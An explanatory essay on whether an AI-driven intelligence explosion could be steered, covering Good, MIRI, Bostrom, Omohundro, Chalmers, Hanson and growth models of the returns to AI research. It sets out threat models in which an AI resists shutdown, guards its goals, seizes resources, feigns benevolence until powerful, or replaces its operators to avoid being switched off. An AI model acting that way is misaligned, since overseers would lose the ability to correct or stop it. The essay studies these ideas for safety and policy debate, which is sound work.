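# Controlled intelligence explosion: can rapid AI self-improvement be steered, and would friendly superintelligence bring utopia?

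## What a controlled intelligence explosion means

A controlled intelligence explosion is a very rapid, AI-driven rise in machine intelligence whose outcome people steer by shaping the systems' goals, the pace of development, or both. Writers who hope for one often also claim that a superintelligence with good goals would then bring benefits large enough to call the result a utopia. The statistician I. J. Good had presented both ideas together by 1959.

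### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could then do the same. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

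Good attached a condition to that last clause: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the passage tend to leave the condition out, as Gizmodo pointed out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, ends the quotation just before it. The omission matters because the condition is strange. Good supposed that the machine would tell its designers how to control it, rather than that they would work this out before switching it on. The machine would tell them only if it were already disposed to help, so on his account any control people have afterwards depends on that disposition.

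Good (1959) had been blunter about the stakes in a research report for IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, good enough that people could set it to work designing a better one. They would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

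Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed the date would be 1978.

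Good's argument does not depend on the missed date, but it has a gap. Even if an ultraintelligent machine could design something better than itself, the successor might be only slightly better or take a long time to arrive, and the third improvement might be harder to find than the second. If the difficulty of the next improvement rises faster than the added intelligence can make up for, progress continues but slows down, so there is no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is a stronger claim than his premises support. He did concede in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

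### The loop in its current form

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (a popular name for the explosion), restated the argument as a sequence of generations, each of which creates more intelligent machines. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Systems that are good at AI research are enough to start it. It doesn't require a single machine that rewrites itself or one that excels at everything.

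*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines this version. Alan Chan works at GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They measure the explosion by its speed relative to normal research, whereas Good measured it by how far machines would surpass people. An observer could in principle check whether events meet the newer definition as they unfold, although Chan and colleagues admit that a precise test has yet to be developed.

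The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, AI systems that are good at research enlarge a company's effective research workforce, because the company can run very many of them at once. Second, that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The first part has begun, in that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

They focus mainly on an explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of chips. This is partly because a company can use improved software for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

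Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, it fades. People can try to fill the gap in Good's argument by estimating r.

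The speed of the loop also depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. A long generation time can slow progress even when r is well above 1. If each successor needs a three-month training run, the developer cannot complete the loop in a week, however clever its automated researchers are, unless it finds a way to improve the same model without training a new one.

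Accounts of an intelligence explosion usually end in superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. MIRI uses an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains. Neither definition includes the system's goals. An AI could meet both while pursuing a goal that no human shares, so a forecast of superintelligence does not by itself imply a good or bad outcome.

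### How the meaning of control changed

The contrast between controlled and uncontrolled explosions comes from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the institute later renamed MIRI. They claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Their claim about the benefit is stronger, because they presented the harm only as a possibility. On their view, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can achieve control.

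For Muehlhauser and Salamon, controlling an intelligence explosion meant that developers would have to give the AI good and stable goals before the explosion began. They considered several ways to do this. The goals had to be stable because the AI would keep improving itself or building successors, and the goals would have to last through every round of changes. The older term for a self-improving AI with stable goals that are good for humanity is Friendly AI, coined by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

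MIRI argues for working on a superintelligence's goals rather than on restraints, because human designers would have to outwit a superintelligence that treats any filter or rule as an obstacle and finds a way round it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects early warnings about AI, including a passage that shows Good had come to a similar view by 1970. When some people proposed standing ready to cut the machine's power, Good replied that it could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and later replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off. He therefore advised watching the machine's motivation. On this view, people exercise control only once, early on, through the machine's designers.

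Chan and colleagues mean something different when they write that policymakers should develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion. They picture the explosion as a very fast series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems, and they ask whether and how public policy should govern those decisions, for instance by attaching safety conditions to further development. Control in this sense is continuous, and governments and developers exercise it over the development process as well as the AI itself. It includes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping that growth.

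Two of the dangers they describe explain why giving AI good goals no longer seems sufficient. One is speed. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another. A society could therefore fall behind even if the leading AI systems behaved as their developers wished. The other danger is power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can check one another only while none of them is vastly better than the rest at thinking and carrying out plans. A government or company with an obedient superintelligence might escape all of those checks, and the system's obedience would make matters worse.

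Still, the older and newer meanings overlap considerably. Both require preparation, in 2012 because the goals had to be in place before the explosion, and in 2026 because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues also count the loss of control over misaligned systems among the gravest risks, so the 2012 problem is still part of the one they describe.

Good had held both views from the start. In his 1959 report, he wanted machines to have the aim of serving human beings, and he favoured research that would lengthen the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones, so that people could adapt. He was arguing for a slower transition, though not yet for pacing as a policy. By 1962 he wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come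 into conflict.

### Five claims in one

The hope that a controlled explosion would lead to utopia contains five claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. An intelligence explosion can happen.
2. Developers can align the systems involved.
3. Institutions can keep the process, and the power it creates, in check.
4. Aligned superintelligence would bring very large benefits.
5. Those benefits would amount to a utopia.

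In the second claim, "alignment" means that an AI system has the goals its developers or users intend. The word also refers to the work of giving it those goals. Alignment is a weaker standard than Friendly AI, because a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned but not friendly to humanity. Achieving alignment would therefore not settle the third claim. The third claim is urgent because of lock-in, a state in which early choices about values or power become very hard to reverse. If a small group gained a decisive advantage during a few fast months, later generations might be unable to undo it.

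The fourth and fifth claims are easy to confuse. MIRI suggests that a superintelligence with the right motivations might cure diseases, greatly lengthen human life and end shortages of food and energy. Those are very large benefits, and Muehlhauser and Salamon make only the fourth claim when they promise that humanity would benefit "enormously". Utopia, the fifth claim, means a future close to the best that people could achieve, not merely one richer or safer than the present.

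Good gave an early example of how they differ. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month once the machines were at work. He also expected the elimination of disease to cause overpopulation and efficient robots to cause unemployment, so the machines would have to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems they caused.

All five claims must hold for the whole to hold, and that is a demanding requirement. Someone who gives each of them four chances in five, on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, gives the whole about one chance in three. (The figures are only an illustration.)

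If one claim is false, though, the others could still be true. Suppose r is below 1, so the first claim is false, and AI progress continues at about its present pace because companies keep adding chips and staff. There would be no explosion to control. But according to Chan and colleagues, the current pace of progress would eventually help deliver the benefits of an explosion, such as medical cures; an explosion would bring them years or decades sooner. The fourth claim could therefore still come true later. Developers would still have to align the systems, but they would have longer to do it.

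The main camps differ over which of these claims they doubt. Sceptics reject the first, or expect hidden obstacles to delay an intelligence explosion for a very long time. People who want to halt the development of superintelligence take the first claim seriously but doubt the second and third. Others think an explosion is possible and steering it is worth attempting. Some of them, like Chan and colleagues, put preparation and oversight first, while others find the fourth claim so strong that they see delay as the main danger.

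## The philosophical case for steering before the explosion begins

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted developers to settle an AI's goals before an explosion begins. The argument for doing things in that order took shape in papers from about 2008 to 2014, and it has four premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake.
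2. Almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and its goals, to improve itself and to gather resources.
3. Once AI systems can improve AI systems, some of them may soon be far more capable than people.
4. People could not correct a system that was far more capable than they are and had reasons to resist.

If the argument holds, the AI's goals have to be right before the explosion begins. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone or to be conscious. But its premises are hedged with "almost" and "may", and the conclusion might not follow if there is an exception to any of them.

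### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that goals and intelligence are independent, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. A system could therefore be superb at planning even if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

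Many people feel that such a clever mind would notice what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that the thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to understand them. His example, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way except that he doesn't mind what will happen to him on a Tuesday, so he plans ahead by choosing agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) added in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness even among people, since some are clever and immoral while others are slow and thoroughly decent.

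The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that an unkind superintelligence is likely, because that depends on how developers build the system. Bostrom thought a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and it is most plausible if programmers have to write the goal themselves.

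### What almost any goal gives a system reason to do

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the case for the second premise with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argued, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to. It can't play chess while it is off, for example, so its goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that people at his lectures had screamed at him over this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew had easily explained it to friends.

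Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one such goal. Keeping one's present goals is another, and Bostrom thought it more basic, because software can copy itself or move to a new body, but a copy with different goals won't pursue the original ones. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues illustrated this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to.

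Better reasoning also helps with most goals, as do energy, matter and computers. Even a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, doesn't by itself limit how much a system would acquire. A system that maximised its chance of success could keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, unless doing so set back another of its goals.

Of these tendencies, keeping one's goals matters most for a controlled explosion. A Friendly AI would protect its good goals through every round of improvement, but a badly designed AI would protect its bad goals just as carefully, including from its own developers.

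Bostrom listed many exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them, or drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. It might not need greater intelligence if it can get reliable advice. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent among equally powerful rivals may find the resources within reach already taken, and Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood the strategic reasoning in such cases. The reasons to acquire resources without limit are strongest for a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition, so the danger depends heavily on whether one system can get that far ahead.

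A more basic doubt is whether an advanced AI has to be an agent with lasting goals. Chalmers assumed that AI systems would have values, but granted that this might be "a sort of anthropomorphism". Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to preserve itself starts from an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. A system that pursued only its current task would have little reason to preserve itself. But companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long projects.

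### Why it would be too late afterwards

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that people would be in no better position to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are to negotiate with people. They expected a machine with almost any final goal, such as solving a famous problem in mathematics, to seek the resources that people depend on. It would recognise that people objected and treat them as a threat.

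A system with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, because a destroyed AI could not work towards its goals. Bostrom warned against relying on a system that cooperates because cooperation happens to serve its goal, since its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better without people. If so, developers could infer little about a system's conduct after an explosion from its good conduct during testing.

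This reasoning is strongest if AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a single jump. If capability rises through many stages, a system partway up may misjudge its own strength or hide its aims badly, and people can learn from its failures while they can still respond.

### The options in 2012

A Friendly AI was the most ambitious option that Muehlhauser and Salamon weighed. Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued that its designers might be able to prove what it was trying to do, though not that it would succeed. Similarly, nobody could have proved that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but inspecting the program might show that it searched for winning positions. The designers would need a strong guarantee because the AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and every one would have to avoid catastrophe. They would also have to work out which goals to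 give it, which is difficult because human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection alone.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a "Nanny AI" to delay the explosion. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, and it would monitor and prevent attempts to build other such systems until people understood the process and its risks better. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers objected that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expected that by the time somebody finished one, somebody else would have built an ordinary AI one level higher, making the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate one, and a single breakaway project could ruin it.

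External constraints, such as keeping the system off the internet, apply only to the team that adopts them, even if the system never gets around them.

Chalmers thought that a question-answering AI with no goals of its own would, on the face of it, pose fewer risks in responsible hands. But he wasn't sure anyone could build a very capable one, since general intelligence might be the easiest route to high capability. He also expected that the arrangement wouldn't last, because someone would eventually build systems with goals.

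The remaining option was for a careful team to get far enough ahead to prevent unsafe rivals from finishing. The team would need a way to stop every competitor in the world. If it planned to use a powerful AI for this, it would first have to make that AI safe.

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that most of the alternatives to a Friendly AI would only delay the problem or be about as hard to achieve as the full solution. The Nanny AI has both faults, since Goertzel intended it as a temporary measure and it would still need stable goals, an ability to police the world without harming it, and a willingness to give up control at the right time. Confinement and question-answering systems would mainly delay the problem. Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that if one team had built and confined a superintelligence, other teams would probably be close behind and might be less cautious, and governments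 racing for the advantage would have reasons to prefer speed to safety.

That is a demanding standard, because a measure that lasts only five years may be enough if researchers find a better one in the meantime. Chalmers thought limited systems might be a useful first step, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom allowed that confinement could serve as an extra precaution while developers worked on a safe AI. The options also look stronger in combination. For example, a confined question-answering system could help with the research on goals.

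### An ordinary conflict between generations?

The economist Robin Hanson (2012) rejected the whole framing in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, describing the worry as a new case of an old conflict. He argued that human capacities have grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster whenever capacities grew faster. Older people therefore live alongside younger ones who are more powerful and whose values they dislike. Hanson thought it hardly mattered whether the descendants were machines or biological. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and he recommended familiar arrangements such as contracts in which the old pay the young to keep certain loyalties.

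He called people who want to thoroughly control how values change "value totalitarians", by analogy with rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. Their plan would work only if every team designing AI agreed to use good values, or if the first successful team stopped all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would require, but he conceded that the plan deserved a place among the possible responses.

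Chalmers answered that the comparison fails because of the difference in power. People might have too little to offer a superintelligence to make a contract worth its while, and it might have no reason to respect a human legal system. He compared this to one human society invading another. In his view, existing institutions would protect people only if the AI's values were already similar enough to theirs, so Hanson's remedy still depends on getting the values right. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that even people willing to be replaced by their "mind children" would have to work hard to ensure that the children were worth it, and not just masses of hardware calculating digits of pi.

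Chalmers has the stronger argument if the power gap opens quickly, but he had not committed himself to that. His timetable allowed decades to get from an AI that exceeds the cleverest human to a superintelligence. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson complained that Chalmers's claims only seemed general, because when pressed he relied on scenarios of sudden takeoff.

Hanson's worry about power is harder to answer. Anyone who accepts that the first team must get the goals right and then hold off every rival gives that team enormous authority over everyone else. The early advocates saw that today's values might be mistaken. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They hoped to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. That goal would leave room for moral progress, but somebody would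 still have to choose it on everyone's behalf.

### How sudden the rise would be

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could go from modest abilities to vastly superhuman ones in weeks or even hours, and could then overpower the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". He argued that an AI could improve itself recursively and that small changes in design can have huge effects, as the difference between chimpanzee and human brains suggests. A related consideration is computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence arrives late, cheap hardware may already be plentiful, so developers could run a vast number of copies almost at once.

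Hanson expected fast growth too. Extrapolating from the farming and industrial eras, he suggested that a new era might double the economy every few months, compared with about every fifteen years in the industrial era. But he thought no single project would outgrow all the others combined, because capability comes from many separate innovations spread across firms that copy and trade with one another. If he was right, there may be no one machine whose goals decide everything, and laws, markets and rival systems would still constrain each AI to some extent.

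Developments since then have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, and their systems need enormous quantities of data and chips, as Hanson's picture would suggest. But general learning methods have beaten systems built from hand-written knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. Neither fact settles what will happen once AI does most of the research.

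Chalmers tried to state the growth premise more carefully, relying on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If that holds at every step, intelligence keeps rising without slowing. But if each gain is half the last, with a 10 per cent improvement followed by 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many steps follow.

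For evidence, Chalmers observed that the modest difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it covers one step, at the human level, and the thesis has to hold over many steps beyond that level. Chalmers later said that his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it. He also reported that a teacher in one of his audiences had parodied the argument. If people could train a superteacher who was better at teaching teachers than any existing teacher, a "teaching explosion" ought to follow. Presumably it wouldn't, because human brains have limited capacity and the returns would diminish. A defender of the original argument has to explain why AI design is different.

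In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the growth premise is a strong claim for which its supporters have offered little evidence. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, and it has taken more and more researchers to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate. A process can also go no faster than its slowest essential part. And physical limits on energy and computation must eventually stop any such growth.

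Thorstad's critique should lower confidence in an intelligence explosion that continues for many generations of AI systems. It is a weaker objection to steering early, because the case for doing so depends only on AI systems becoming much more capable than people, and a short burst of progress might be enough for that. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be far more capable than us even if it reasoned no better than they did.

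Two of the premises are also in tension. An AI that wants to preserve its goals has a reason not to build a more capable successor unless it knows how to give the successor the same goals. Chalmers noted that an AI might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was against its interests, and he thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to prevent an explosion. So the difficulty of alignment could slow the self-improvement loop. This is not a reliable safeguard, though, since one system that valued further progress for its own sake might keep the loop going.

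### Systems that learn from human text

In 2012, advocates of Friendly AI pictured programmers writing a goal into a transparent design. In a passage Hanson quoted, Muehlhauser and Salamon were wary of opaque systems because these "may not have a clear 'slot' in which to specify desirable goals". Today's large language models have no such slot. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a network predicts human writing well, then train it further to behave in ways people approve of and to succeed at particular tasks. Any goals the network has come from this process.

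Bostrom had written that a digital mind made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model has a looser link to human motives, because it learns from what people have written and does not copy how they think. Still, it starts much closer to human concerns than a machine told to count grains of sand.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think this makes a great difference. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they argued that ordinary human values are simple enough, and common enough in the training text, for a system to learn them early, before it can carry out dangerous plans. Developers can also read and change every number in the network, which nobody can do with a human brain. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), they attacked the step from "most possible goals are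 bad" to "training will probably produce a bad one". They pointed out that the same kind of counting implies that neural networks should nearly always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, when in practice they usually succeed. This is a good objection, which does not refute the orthogonality thesis but removes much of the pessimism that people have drawn from it.

At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like "maternal instincts", because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He accepted that capable systems would try to survive and gain control, and admitted that he didn't know how to build the instincts in. His proposal is close to the old idea of Friendly AI. As with that idea, developers would have to instil the right motive before the system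 surpassed them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defended the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They wrote that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. They compared training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who spread their genes, yet produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, they argued, a system that behaves well in training may have acquired strange desires that only happened to produce good behaviour there. They also argued that learning to predict people does not make a system resemble them, just as learning to play a drunk does not make an actor drunk.

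In his review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a system in many situations and change it when they dislike what they see. He also thought the step from imperfect alignment to catastrophe was too quick, since an AI with somewhat wrong goals might still prefer bargaining to war. Another reviewer, Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden takeoff, an assumption the book barely supports. Hanson had identified the same weak point in 2008.

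Current models discuss ethics fluently, so there is now little doubt that they understand human values. But Bostrom's thesis was always about motives, and a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Belrose and Pope have made it more plausible that training on human text initially gives a system decent motives. It is much less clear that those motives would last through many rounds of further training, especially if automated researchers did the training and rewarded results above all.

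### Why MIRI stopped trying to build Friendly AI

In 2010, staff at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, considered a global restriction on AI and put the idea aside. Yudkowsky and colleagues reasoned that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because of the benefits and competitive advantage that advanced AI would bring. The institute therefore made Friendly AI its main approach. It also expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer.

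The plan depended on designers who understood an AI well enough to state its goals and prove that they were stable. But the rapid progress came from neural networks, which nobody understands that well. The institute made slow progress in its mathematical research, and at the end of 2020 it reported that the main line of work it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that the institute would now put policy work and public communication first, to seek an international halt to the development of more capable general AI. By then, the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to listen.

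MIRI still held the same premises but had changed its estimate of what people could do. If an AI's goals must be right before an explosion begins, and nobody will know in time how to make them right, the remaining option is to prevent the explosion. Someone who doubts the premises has less reason to accept this conclusion. If Hanson is right that no single project will outgrow the rest, or Belrose and Pope are right that decent values are easy to instil, continuing development with careful correction is more reasonable than MIRI thinks.

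The old objection about enforcement also remains. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then get there first. In 2010 the institute expected powerful AI to come from new insights into software, perhaps when plenty of suitable hardware already existed, and inspectors could hardly have found such a project. But the most capable systems now need very large data centres and specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments would have a better chance of monitoring compliance with a treaty.

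## Mathematical models of how fast an explosion could run

Chalmers's proportionality thesis left open how much each gain in AI would add to the next. Economists can quantify this by writing an equation for how fast researchers produce improvements, then assuming that the improvements themselves supply more researchers. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

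### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency: if developers can match last year's results with a third of the computation, A has tripled. Let E stand for the amount of research labour. The equation is then

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about half, because some of them repeat each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

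Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional rise in A per year:

growth rate = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the rate by about a quarter, so a company has to keep hiring to hold the rate steady.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

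growth rate ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, and fades if λ is smaller.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems have produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

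Researchers use r for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, which in this model is λ/β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. From here on, r means λ/β.

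### A worked example

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and AI takes over the research when efficiency is tripling each year, the growth rate then scales with A^0.2. A therefore has to rise 100,000-fold for progress to run ten times as fast, which takes about 4.1 years. (The time is 0.9 divided by the product of λ − β and the starting growth rate, which is 1.10 a year for something that triples annually.) Each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before.

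Chan and colleagues calculate that the same tenfold speed-up would take only about 1.5 years. Developers would then be making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. In their supplement, they set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 by averaging estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. They also assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Since λ − β is now 0.39, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, and A has to rise only about 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast. The larger exponent accounts for most of the reduction. It would cut the 4.1 years to about 2.1 by itself, and the faster start brings the total down to 17 months.

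| | λ | β | r = λ/β | Ord's 1 + λ − β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.4 years | about 370-fold |
| The same, with both exponents halved | 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 2.7 years | about 130,000-fold |

The worked example has the higher r but takes almost three times as long. So r shows whether progress would accelerate, but estimating how quickly also requires λ − β and the starting pace.

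This is a problem for the 1.5-year figure, because Ho and Whitfill warn that their data cannot determine λ and β separately with any confidence. They hope only that the ratio is reasonably reliable. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated effort should make output less than double. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but nearly doubles the time.

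The calculation might also underestimate the speed of an explosion. It starts from today's pace of progress, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of automated researchers join a company that employs a few thousand people.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. As proxies for research labour and output, they used the number of papers published in each field and existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

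Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of improvement for each field, with no year-by-year record, so they had to assume that progress was constant. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for example, commonly use residual connections, which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. If the number of researchers left out of the count has grown more slowly than the number included, the true r is higher than the estimate. Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period, and some software improvements help only in very large training runs, so the estimates may credit research with some progress that came from the added chips.

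Ho and Whitfill used a second method to estimate r for language models, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computation rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Giving computation two-thirds of the weight, they estimated r at about 0.96, just under the threshold.

It is also unclear what A should measure. If software needs less computing power to run, a company can run more copies of the same AI researcher. If it needs less to train, the company can build a more capable one. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and to apply them Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it, which they call potentially questionable. Ord observes that the usual model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill similarly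 point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. But one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not, in which case a model that counts only the number of researchers could underestimate the acceleration.

Overall, r seems to be around 1, with more of the evidence above that threshold than below it. The estimates also describe research in which chips and data were growing along with labour, whereas in a software-driven explosion the supply of chips would stay fixed.

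### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, and a company with a million times as many researchers but the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments. Ho and Whitfill suppose that labour and computation both contribute to research, with computation accounting for about two-thirds of the effect. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its original value. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

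One reply is that this correction is too harsh, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so both inputs to research grow. But this holds only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs, each experiment will still take up a large share of the chips, because developers use the extra efficiency to train bigger models.

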